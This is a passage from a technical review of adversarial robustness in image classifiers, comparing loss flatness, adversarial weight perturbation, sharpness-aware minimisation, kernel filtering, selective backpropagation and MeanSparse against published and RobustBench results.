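With relative measures, flatness and robustness are clearly associated among adversarially trained networks. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. After 200 epochs, its robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images, whereas ordinary training leaves a gap of less than 10 points between training and test accuracy. Test robustness had peaked at epoch 103 and then declined while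 training robustness kept improving, which is called robust overfitting. Moving the weights in random directions raised the loss on attacked images only a little before the peak, but more and more steeply after it.

Two earlier groups looked for this pattern and did not find it. They computed adversarial images once, from the original weights, and reused them after changing the weights. Those images are less effective against the changed weights, so the measured loss is too low. Pravin and colleagues' scores for filtered networks have the same weakness. Wu, Xia and Wang avoided it by computing new adversarial images for each changed network.

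Stutz and colleagues then compared many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using two measures of flatness. Both are based on the robust loss, which is the loss on images attacked at 8/255, with the attack recomputed after the weights change. The average-case measure is the mean rise in robust loss over ten random weight changes, each limited to half the length of the weights in each layer. The worst-case measure uses a joint search for the most harmful weight and image changes, with the weight change limited to 0.075% of the length of each layer's weights. In the table, lower values of either measure mean a flatter network. Both measures are taken at the end of training, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

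| Training method | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust accuracy with early stopping | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| SiLU in place of ReLU | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
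| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU, Entropy-SGD is a training algorithm that seeks flat regions, and AutoAugment distorts the training images in varied ways. Across all the networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Stutz and colleagues note that worst-case flatness is more sensitive to the permitted size of the weight change, which makes it harder to compare between methods.

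The association has several exceptions. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network by the average-case measure, but its robust accuracy was nearly ten points below that of the network trained with extra images. The SiLU network was less flat than the baseline by that measure but somewhat more robust. Early stopping, which selects the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, also removes most of the differences, reducing the advantage of adversarial weight perturbation over plain adversarial training from 8.5 points to 1.0. Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping selects flatter networks, which fits their account but also means that flatness mostly reflects how far a network has overfitted.

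The high correlation is also for robust loss, not robust accuracy. During robust overfitting, the loss on attacked test images reaches about 4, well above the 2.3 a network would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. Such high values come from confident wrong answers, and making these less confident lowers the loss without correcting them. Part of the correlation may therefore come from differences in confidence.

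Both measures include attacked images, and all these networks had adversarial training, so the results do not show that an ordinary network that tolerates weight changes will also withstand attacks. Stutz and colleagues did not expect flatness of the loss on clean images to predict robustness.

(The word "flatness" can also refer to changes in the input. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) relates robust overfitting to how steeply the loss rises with the image, and finds that adversarial training flattens that slope near the training images but not across the data as a whole. That is a property of the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights does not affect it.)

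### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang also tried to produce flatness directly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a second attack to adversarial training, this time on the weights:

minimise over w [ maximum over allowed v of [ average over x of [ maximum over allowed x′ of L(w + v, x′) ] ] ]

The image change is separate for each example, while the weight change v is the same for the whole batch. The change to each layer's weights can be at most γ times the length of those weights, where γ is typically 0.005 or 0.01. Each training step works as follows:

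1. Attack the batch of images with ten steps of PGD, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and move the weights in the direction that raises this loss, up to the limit γ.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights, return to the original weights, and update them with that gradient.

The second and third steps are much like SAM, except that they use adversarial images. Because the method finds v in a single step, it adds about 8% to training time.

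On a ResNet-18, AWP raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. At each model's best epoch, accuracy was 52.79% without AWP and 55.39% with it. Most of the ten-point improvement therefore came from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. AWP still improved on early stopping, and on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, it raised the best AutoAttack result of every training method Wu, Xia and Wang tested.

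| Training method | Robust accuracy without AWP | Robust accuracy with AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |

TRADES penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images, and MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. With AWP, clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point for plain adversarial training and rose slightly for TRADES and MART.

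Wu, Xia and Wang pointed out that the flattest network was not the most robust. Among the existing methods they compared, adversarial training with early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness. Training had stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. Raising γ to 0.02 in AWP made the loss even flatter but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images. Even a network that gives the same answer to every input can be perfectly flat. Flatness helps to carry robustness over from training images to new ones, so it is useful only if the network has first become robust on the training images.

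Random weight noise showed even more clearly that two networks can be about equally flat but differ in how well they withstand attacks. The noise had to be as large as the weights themselves (γ = 1) to make the loss as flat as AWP did with γ = 0.005. Noise of that size interfered with training and lowered test robustness, while noise below γ = 0.3 hardly changed either flatness or robustness.

Stutz and colleagues found that random weight changes predict robustness better than worst-case ones, but worst-case changes can still be more useful in training. Small random noise barely raises the loss, so training against it corrects little, whereas a worst-case change of the same size raises the loss a lot.

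### Sharpness-aware minimisation without adversarial training

AWP improves networks that already train on attacked images. A stronger test of the connection is whether weight perturbation alone can protect a network that has only seen clean ones. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argued that it can, and described SAM and adversarial training as duals. Their argument starts from the fact that input changes and weight changes both alter the output of a linear layer. They write SAM as the formula for adversarial training with the change moved from the input to the weights:

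minimise over w the average of [ maximum over allowed Δ of L(w + Δ, x) ]

Placing the maximum inside the average gives each example its own weight change, which makes the match look closer than it is. Yoo and Yoon write SAM with the maximum outside the average, and SAM is normally run with one weight change for a whole batch.

Zhang and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about a linear classifier. One of its inputs is reliable: a small change cannot reverse its sign, although it sometimes points to the wrong class. The other n inputs are weak, each shifted by only a small amount η towards the correct class, so an attacker can reverse them easily. Both training methods raise the ratio of the weight on the reliable input to the total weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training with input changes of up to ε multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε), while SAM with weight changes of up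 to ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the ratio and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. SAM's effect is tiny unless the weight change is much larger than the input change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not carry over directly to networks with several layers.

In their experiments, SAM made a clear difference. They trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them with AutoAttack under an ℓ2 limit of 32/255.

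| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 20 points without lowering clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 48 to 53 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 10. These tests used a very weak attack. Its ℓ2 limit of 32/255 allows a total change of length 0.125, while changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, about 14 times as long. Zhang and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for SAM at the standard 8/255, and an improvement under such a small attack does not imply one at that size.

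For weak attacks, a fair comparison is between SAM and adversarial training that uses weak attacks. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 gave 58.6% robust accuracy and 72.1% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was more than twice that of SAM in the table, but its clean accuracy was about six and a half points lower. SAM is attractive mainly to someone who cannot give up any clean accuracy or cannot spare the extra computation that adversarial training needs.

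The size of the gain also varies. SAM raised robust accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.0% on a wider ResNet, and from 21.3% to 24.2% on a vision transformer. For ResNet-18 with ρ = 0.3, the paper gives robust accuracy as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another, so the exact relation between ρ and robustness is unclear. Crawford and colleagues' result may mean that SAM helps mostly with images whose predicted class very small changes could already flip.

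In a small test on text, SAM compared better with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then attacked it by replacing words in the reviews. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Adding reviews altered by one attack to the training data helped about as much as SAM against that attack, but gave little or no protection against the other.

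### How far flatness can guarantee robustness

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to derive input robustness from flatness. They divide a network into a feature extractor φ, which includes everything up to the last hidden layer, and a final layer of weights w that turns the features into class scores. They assume that the features change by at most L times the change in the input and have length at least r. By the first-layer equivalence, applied here to the last layer, an input change of length δ then has the same effect as a change in w of relative size at most Lδ/r.

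Their measure of sharpness, which is low when the loss is flat, multiplies the curvature of the loss by the squared length of the weights, so it corrects for the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described. For the usual loss it has a simple form:

κ = ‖w‖² × ‖φ(x)‖² × sum over classes of p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the network gives to each class. For a network at a minimum of the loss and inputs of length at most 1, they prove that an attack of length δ raises the loss by at most

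(δ²L² / 2r²) × κ + (δ³L⁶ / 24r³) × k × m

where k is the number of classes and m the number of features. A flatter network has a smaller first term, but the second term doesn't depend on flatness at all. Even if κ is zero, the bound only guarantees that the loss rises by no more than a chosen amount t for attacks up to length

(r / L²) × (24t / km)^(1/3)

For example, with ten classes, 512 features and r = L = 10, limiting the rise in loss to 2.3 gives a safe length of about 0.022. Making the network flatter cannot increase this length further, and doubling L cuts it to a quarter. Walter and colleagues did not intend the bound as a practical certificate.

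By assuming a minimum, the theorem also leaves out a term for the gradient that appears in the general version of the bound. At the end of training, the gradient may be close to zero on average over all the examples, but it is zero on a single example only if the network is completely certain of the right answer. The argument that the last layer determines the curvature of the whole network covers ReLU networks but not transformers, whose attention layers add curvature of their own.

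A more basic problem is that confidence alone can make the loss flat. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, right or wrong, every p in the formula for κ is close to 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is close to 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), the three-weight classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.82. For a yes-or-no classifier, the sum over classes becomes a single p(1 − p), so κ = 5.25 × 3 × 0.149, or about 2.3. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the score to 15 and lowers κ to about 0.0005, but the same input change of 0.5 still flips the answer. Using a relative measure of flatness doesn't prevent this, because the rescaling changes the network's confidence.

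Walter and colleagues applied the same operation, multiplying the last layer of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. This changes the flatness but leaves every prediction the same if the layer has no biases. With larger factors, the loss stayed nearly constant over a longer stretch of the path from a clean image to an attacked one, then rose sharply. The flat region around each image was too small to prevent an attack from changing the label.

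Sharpness, measured after each step of a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, rose at first, peaked around the point where the prediction changed, and then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. Adversarial images therefore often sit in very flat regions. The pattern was similar for four types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Measuring flatness at a single image cannot show whether the network's answer is correct.

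### Changing weights and inputs together

Other researchers have bounded both kinds of change in one theory without treating them as equivalent. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, used the fact that many ReLU neurons output zero on any given input. A neuron whose sum is well below zero will stay off under a small change, so for nearby inputs the network behaves exactly like a smaller one without that neuron. The smaller network usually amplifies changes less. If one leaves out a chosen set of inactive neurons, the prediction cannot change under any input change shorter than

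the smaller of R and M / (2 × A × G)

Here R is the distance the input can move before any of the chosen neurons might switch on, and M is the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score. A is the largest singular value of the last layer, and G is an upper limit on how much the reduced network before that layer can amplify a change. For example, suppose M = 2, A = 1 and the full network has G = 5. The guaranteed distance is then 0.2. If leaving out some inactive neurons lowers G to 2.5, the distance calculated from M, A and G rises to 0.4, but if those neurons are certain to stay off only within a distance of 0.3, the guarantee is 0.3. Leaving out more neurons lowers both G and R, so the best choice balances the two and differs from input to input. In the paper's experiments, accounting for inactive neurons reduced the estimated amplification by a factor of two to three.

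Muthukumar and Sulam then let the weights and the input change at the same time. They required the chosen neurons to stay off for every allowed combination of the two, and measured how much a weight change could shift the output on an attacked input. In the resulting bound on robust loss for new examples, the attack size ν enters as ν/m, where m is the number of training examples, compared with ν/√m in earlier bounds. With 50,000 examples, that makes the attack's contribution about 220 times smaller, other constants being equal. Like AWP's result, this one concerns how well robustness on the training data carries over to new data, and it still depends on the network being robust on the training data.

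Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, added random noise to both the weights and the input. Their classifier runs the network many times with different noise and returns the most common answer. They proved a bound on its error on new data that holds even when an attacker changes each input by up to a certain distance. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. Both the error bound and that distance depend partly on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix.

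These singular values matter for both kinds of sensitivity because each layer can amplify a disturbance, and a disturbance passes through the later layers in the same way whether it began in the input or in the weights. However, the combined effect of the layers is what matters. In the two-weight network, dividing a by 10 and multiplying w by 10 lowers one layer's largest singular value but leaves the network exactly as easy to attack.

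## Filtering weights: singular-value thresholds and selective retraining

A layer's largest singular value limits how much the layer can amplify a disturbance, so lowering it might protect a trained network without retraining. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* lowers the largest singular value of the non-fragile kernels in the first convolutional layer and multiplies the fragile kernels by a factor greater than one. A later method from the same group retrains the network but blocks updates to the layers that score as fragile.

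### Capping some kernels and amplifying others

The 2021 method starts from the labels that the single-kernel removals produced. The researchers assumed that the non-fragile kernels contribute little because they contain Gaussian noise, and set out to remove that noise:

1. Write the weights of each non-fragile kernel as a row of numbers and stack the rows into a matrix K. Forty kernels with 27 weights each give 40 rows and 27 columns.
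2. Decompose the matrix as K = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are patterns of weights at right angles to one another. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of each pattern, and U records how much of each pattern each kernel contains.
3. Compute a threshold τ from the size of the matrix and an assumed noise level.
4. Lower every singular value above τ to τ, and leave the others alone.
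5. Rebuild the matrix as K̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, where Σ̃ holds the capped singular values, and put its rows back into the network as kernels.
6. Multiply every fragile kernel by α = 1 + ‖K − K̃‖₂.

The norm in the last step is the largest singular value of the part that capping removed. Suppose the three non-fragile kernels are (4, 0, 0), (0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3). Each responds to a different input, so the patterns are the three inputs and the singular values are 4, 1.5 and 0.3. A threshold of 1 turns the kernels into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3). The largest reduction is 3, so the method multiplies the fragile kernels by 4. Real kernels overlap, so the method needs the decomposition to find the patterns they share.

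Pravin's thesis gives a different formula for α, in which K is the matrix of fragile kernels but K̃ still comes from the non-fragile ones. With 24 fragile and 40 non-fragile kernels, the two matrices have different shapes, so their difference is undefined and the 2021 formula is presumably the intended one. The thesis also contradicts itself about which kernels to strengthen. Its overview proposes amplifying the non-fragile kernels and leaving the fragile ones unchanged.

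### The Gavish and Donoho threshold

The threshold comes from a problem in statistics. Somebody observes a matrix Y = X + σZ, where X has only a few patterns, Z is random noise and σ is the noise level, and wants to recover X. Hard thresholding keeps every singular value of Y above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Gavish and Donoho worked out the best place for the threshold in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013). For a matrix with m rows, n columns and β = m/n, it is

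τ = λ(β) × √n × σ

λ(β) = √( 2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)) )

For a square matrix, λ is 4/√3, or about 2.31. The largest singular value of pure noise is about 2√n × σ, so a λ just above 2 would be enough to remove the noise. Gavish and Donoho proved that the higher value is better, because a pattern barely stronger than the noise comes out so distorted that keeping it adds more error than dropping it. Their result applies in the limit of very large matrices, so it may not hold exactly for a stack of 40 small kernels.

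The 2021 method uses the same λ, but its printed threshold is λ(β) × √(nε), where ε is the noise level. This matches the original formula if ε is the variance σ², but differs a lot if ε is σ. For a 40-by-27 matrix and the researchers' value of 0.015, the original formula gives a threshold of about 0.20 and the printed one gives about 1.63. The researchers chose ε by a systematic search instead of estimating it from the weights, so in practice it is a setting that raises or lowers the threshold.

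A larger problem is that capping is not hard thresholding. For the three kernels above and a threshold of 1, the results are:

| Treatment | Singular values | Greatest gain | Factor α for the fragile kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1.5, 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| Capping | 1, 1, 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hard thresholding | 4, 1.5, 0 | 4 | 1.3 |

Hard thresholding removes the weak pattern, which the theory treats as noise, whereas capping leaves it unchanged and shrinks the strong ones, which the theory treats as signal. In the example, capping increases the weakest pattern's strength relative to the strongest from less than a tenth to almost a third. It also keeps all three patterns, although *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* describes the aim as recovering a lower-rank matrix, meaning one with fewer patterns. The optimality proof therefore doesn't support capping. Capping could still be useful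 as a limit on gain, but that would need its own justification.

### What amplification does to an attack

The researchers amplified the fragile kernels so that an attacker would need a larger change to disturb them. But a kernel with weights four times as large responds four times as strongly to both the image and the attack. For example, multiplying all the weights of the three-weight classifier by the same factor leaves it just as easy to fool.

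In a ResNet, the effect also depends on the batch normalisation layer after the convolution. Suppose a fragile kernel's channel has a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 2, and an attack lowers an activation from 6 to 5. The normalised value falls from 1 to 0.5. Amplifying the kernel by 4 raises the two activations to 24 and 20, which the old statistics normalise to 10 and 8. The attack now moves the signal by 2 instead of 0.5, and even the clean signal is far outside the range the later layers were trained on. If the statistics are recomputed, the normalised values return to 1 and 0.5, and the amplification has no effect.

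It can also undo the benefit of the cap for the layer as a whole. If the fragile kernels in the example have a greatest gain of 2, the layer's greatest gain before the procedure is at most √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5. Afterwards it is at least 8, because the amplified kernels alone have a gain of 8.

Pravin writes that the amplification equals the reduction in the non-fragile kernels, so the layer's magnitude stays the same. The formula does not ensure this, because it calculates α, a multiplication factor, from the amount of weight removed. If all the weights in the example and the threshold were ten times as large, the capping would remove 30 instead of 3, and α would be 31 instead of 4. Yet the original network would compute the same answers at either scale, given matching normalisation statistics.

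### The reported effect of filtering

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* tests the method on a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST for ten epochs, then reruns the adversarial targeting algorithm. The share of images whose attack disturbed the fragile kernels more than the others was lower in the filtered network than in the original. The paper concludes that filtering improves robustness, but it does not report the filtered network's accuracy on attacked or clean images. It also does not report whether filtering raised the probability of the correct class on attacked images, which was its own criterion for success.

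The researchers had some reason to regard a lower share as a good sign. As training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 went from 10 to 100 epochs, the network's accuracy under FGSM rose, and the attacks divided more evenly between fragile and non-fragile kernels, at least for small ε. But accuracy on clean images also rose, and many other things change over 90 epochs, so the trend does not show that editing the kernels to even out the disturbance would make a network more accurate under attack.

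The direction of the result is also surprising. For a given change to the image, multiplying the fragile kernels by α increases their distances by the same factor, and capping cannot increase the sum of the squared distances over the non-fragile kernels. The share of images that disturb the fragile kernels more than the non-fragile ones should therefore normally rise. Perhaps the researchers computed new attacks for the modified network, whose image changes excited the fragile kernels less. The code may also differ from the printed formulas.

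Measuring the filtered network's accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack attacks computed from its own weights would settle whether the method works. Testing the cap and the amplification separately would show which of them matters. Applying both to randomly labelled kernels would show whether the fragile label contributes anything.

### Selective backpropagation

The second method changes the training instead of the finished weights. In his thesis, Pravin first suggested it for single kernels, as a mask that treats the weight updates of fragile and non-fragile kernels differently. Pravin and colleagues applied the idea to whole layers and called it selective backpropagation:

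1. Train the network on clean images for some epochs.
2. Run the synaptic filter over each layer, and compare the scaled accuracy on clean images with that on FGSM images to get the layer's score.
3. Label the layers with negative scores fragile.
4. Continue training on clean images, but set the gradient to zero in the fragile layers, so that only the robust and antifragile layers learn.

The update to a layer's weights w is then

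w ← w − η × m × ∇L

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss for that layer, and m is 0 for a fragile layer and 1 for any other. (The formula shows plain gradient descent. The researchers trained their networks with Adam, which moves the weights by a running average of past gradients, so a layer can keep moving for a while after its gradient becomes zero.) A layer with a score of −0.001 stops learning altogether, while one with a score of +0.001 learns at full speed.

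The reasoning is that fragile layers are important for accuracy on attacked images, so further training on clean images should not overwrite them. This depends on the sign of the score, which the researchers define inconsistently. The procedure also never trains the networks on attacked images, so although freezing can preserve a layer's existing resistance, the other layers are not trained to resist attacks.

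Pravin and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet under FGSM attacks. Selective backpropagation gave higher accuracy than regular training, the only baseline, on all three datasets. The improvement was smallest on MNIST, which they attribute to the simplicity of the digits. They published the results as curves without exact figures. In the abstract, they also claim an improvement for ShuffleNet, but they plot results only for ResNet-18.

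Each curve is an average over networks saved every ten epochs from epoch 10 to epoch 100. A method that learns faster at the start can raise this average without producing a better network at the end. The method also chooses layers using scores based on test accuracy, and the improvement is measured on the same test images, which may slightly overstate it. Scoring the layers on a separate set of images would avoid this.

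### Heart signals and radar

Pravin also tried selective backpropagation on smaller networks for signals. One takes a short stretch of a noisy heart recording and chooses which of two noise filters, wavelet or elliptical, would clean it better. To train it, he added Gaussian noise to recordings of normal heartbeats. Because he had the clean originals, he could calculate which filter worked better and use that as the correct answer.

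Two more networks classify radar recordings of people exercising. One recognises six activities, including squats, star jumps and walking, and the other labels movements as low, medium or high intensity. Pravin used FGSM scores to choose which layers to freeze, then tested the networks under both FGSM and PGD.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signals | Effect of selective backpropagation under FGSM and PGD |
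|---|---|---|
| Heart-signal filter choice | 92.8% with regular training, 96.3% with selective | Higher accuracy under both |
| Six radar activities | 74.2%; the curves show a rise with selective training | Higher accuracy under both as the attack grows |
| Radar movement intensity | 80% to 84%, depending on the passage | Higher average accuracy under both as the attack grows |

The thesis gives the heart-signal result as 96.4% in one place and 96.3% in another. It again reports the results under attack only as curves. Testing with PGD is better than testing with FGSM alone, but it doesn't rule out gradient masking. Attacks on one-dimensional signals have no standard size like the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, so readers can't compare these networks with the ranked image classifiers.

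The radar data are also limited, since they come from two people and the intensity network had only 255 training signals and 135 test signals. Each test signal changes the accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, and an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 3 points. Pravin averaged over ten trained networks, which reduces the effect of random starting weights but not the effect of the small test set. He also produced the signals by removing different frequency bands from the original recordings. If he then divided them at random, versions of the same squat could be in both the training set and the test set.

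The rise in accuracy on clean signals may have little to do with fragility. Freezing part of a network leaves fewer weights that can adapt to the training examples, which can prevent overfitting when data are scarce. Pravin suggests instead that the robust and antifragile parameters also govern how the networks handle the random noise in the recordings. Either effect would improve results on both clean and attacked signals, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them.

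### Controls and the cost of scoring

Freezing randomly chosen layers would be the most informative control. Suppose regular training gives 30% accuracy under attack, selective backpropagation gives 38%, and freezing random layers with about the same number of weights gives 37%. The scores would then account for only one of the eight points gained. The random choice would have to be repeated many times because layers differ so much in size and position. Freezing the layers with positive scores and training the others would also be a useful test, especially because the sign of the score is in doubt. If this helped as much as the original choice, the labels would be irrelevant.

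A comparison with regular training that uses early stopping or a lower learning rate would show how much of the gain comes simply from moving the weights less. Neither the 2023 paper nor the thesis chapter on signals includes any of these comparisons.

Pravin describes the method as needing less computation than regular training because fewer layers receive updates, but scoring the layers takes a lot of computation. ResNet-18 has 21 convolutional and linear layers. Testing each at 25 thresholds on 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images takes 10.5 million forward passes. Ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images take about as much computation as 1.5 million forward passes, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. Scoring every ten epochs therefore brings the total to about eight times the computation of ordinary training, close to that of adversarial training with a ten-step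 attack. Scoring on a few hundred images would take much less computation but give noisier results.

Freezing a layer saves only the calculation of that layer's weight gradients. Backpropagation must still pass through the layer to reach the trainable layers before it.

### Limiting the gain of every layer

Other methods limit gain during training and apply the limit to all the layers. The simplest adds the square of each layer's largest singular value to the loss, so that training favours layers with low gain. Another, spectral normalisation, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which fixes the greatest gain at 1. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, push all the singular values towards 1. After each ordinary update, they apply

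W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

where β is a small step size. This changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, for example, 1.5 falls to 1.31, 0.3 rises to 0.33, and 1 stays the same. The 2021 cap lowers the strong patterns but never raises the weak ones.

If a whole network has a gain of at most 1, an attack of length δ can shift the difference between two class scores by at most √2 × δ. At the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, δ can be as large as 1.74, so no attack within that limit could overturn a lead of more than 2.46. Such a lead is hard to reach with so low a gain. Capping the gain of only the first layer does not give this guarantee, because any later layer can amplify the disturbance.

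Convolutions and skip connections complicate the calculation. The singular values of a stack of kernels describe the response to a single patch, but a 3-by-3 convolution normally uses each pixel in nine overlapping patches. Its gain on a whole image can be up to √9 = 3 times the stack's largest singular value. For example, a kernel with nine weights of 1/3 has a singular value of 1, but it turns a uniform image of brightness 0.2 into a map with values of 0.6. Capping the stack's singular values at 1 therefore guarantees only that the layer's gain is at most 3.

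If the layers inside a residual block have a gain of 1, the whole block can have a gain of 2, because the skip connection adds the input back. ResNet-18 has eight such blocks in a row, which allows a total gain of up to 2⁸ = 256. Parseval networks avoid this growth by taking a weighted average of the two paths' outputs instead of adding them.

Guarantees also tend to lower clean accuracy a lot. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking includes a five-layer network trained with provable limits on how far its outputs can move. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images at 8/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the guarantee is very tight. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

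### Low-rank weights and noise filters in the first layer

Hard thresholding produces low-rank weights, which discard the weak patterns and leave the strong ones at full gain. Whether this helps depends on how strong the image and the attack are along each pattern. Suppose an image patch has strengths 2, 1 and 0.1 along the three patterns in the earlier example, and an attack adds 0.1 along each. The table compares the length of the resulting signal with that of the disturbance.

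| Treatment | Length of clean signal | Length of disturbance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.14 | 0.428 | 19.0 |
| Capping at 1 | 2.24 | 0.145 | 15.5 |
| Hard thresholding at 1 | 8.14 | 0.427 | 19.1 |

Capping reduces the disturbance by two thirds but reduces the signal by even more, because it weakens the patterns in which the signal is strongest. Hard thresholding slightly improves the ratio of signal to disturbance by dropping a pattern that contains equal amounts of both. An attacker who knows the weights can put the whole disturbance into the strongest pattern, where hard thresholding offers no protection.

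Adversarial training appears to produce a kind of noise filter by itself. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the 3-by-3 kernels of adversarially trained networks with those of ordinary networks of the same design, and found that the adversarially trained kernels were more varied and closer to orthogonal. Some of the largest differences were in the first layer, whose kernels could partly remove an attack's changes to the input. These kernels developed together with the rest of the network, so the comparison does not show that giving an ordinary network similar kernels would protect it.

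Mądry and colleagues saw a simple version of this in their adversarially trained MNIST network, where some first-layer kernels had learned to threshold single pixels. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.3) outputs zero for a black pixel, even after an attack raises that pixel from 0 to 0.3. A white pixel that falls from 1 to 0.7 still produces 0.4. This works because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white. In a colour photograph, values between 0 and 0.3 contain much of the picture, and the same threshold would erase it.

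At the 2025 AAAI conference, Janani Suresh and colleagues proposed building a filter into the first layer of a network without adversarial training. They used more and larger kernels, along with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region. Large kernels can average out random noise. If a 7-by-7 kernel takes the mean of 49 pixels, independent random changes of size ε typically shift its output by only ε/7. But an attacker who raises all 49 pixels by ε shifts the output by the full ε. Good results on random noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks, and such a filter needs testing with attacks computed through it. The April 2026 version of the RobustBench CIFAR-10 ranking does not include the method.

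### MeanSparse: thresholding the signals

MeanSparse (2024) applies a threshold to the activations and leaves the weights alone. It works on a network that has already had adversarial training. For each channel, it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations, and replaces an activation a as follows:

a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ tσ, and a → a otherwise

The setting t controls how much variation the operator removes. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

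In a channel with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and t = 0.2, the operator erases differences from the mean of up to 0.4. An attack that moves an activation from 4.3 to 3.7 has no effect, because both values become 4. But an attack that moves it from 4.3 to 4.5 changes the output from 4 to 4.5, so the operator turns a change of 0.2 into one of 0.5. Thresholding therefore blocks some disturbances and enlarges others, and its net effect depends on whether an attacker can find the ones that cross the threshold.

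The threshold also makes adversarial perturbations harder to find by gradient. Inside the erased range the output is constant, so its slope is zero and a gradient attack gets no information from that activation. The MeanSparse paper reported gains under AutoAttack on several of the strongest networks available. RobustBench later listed results from an adapted attack using both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. This attack applies the threshold normally but replaces its slope with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The figures below are for attacks of size 8/255, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset.

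| Dataset and original network | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain of one to two points became a loss of 0.4 to 2.1 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, the gain under AutoAttack was already tiny, from 59.56% to 59.64%. MeanSparse may still make some attacks harder to compute, but it did not improve the worst known result on these CIFAR networks.

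The same RobustBench ranking includes a network with a different kind of addition, a block that follows a differential equation and is designed to make small disturbances die away. The original network had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the version with the block reached 71.28% under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried adversarial images computed from the original network, an attack that needed no smooth approximation. Capped or selectively retrained networks could easily be tested the same way, since the unmodified network is always available to generate the images.

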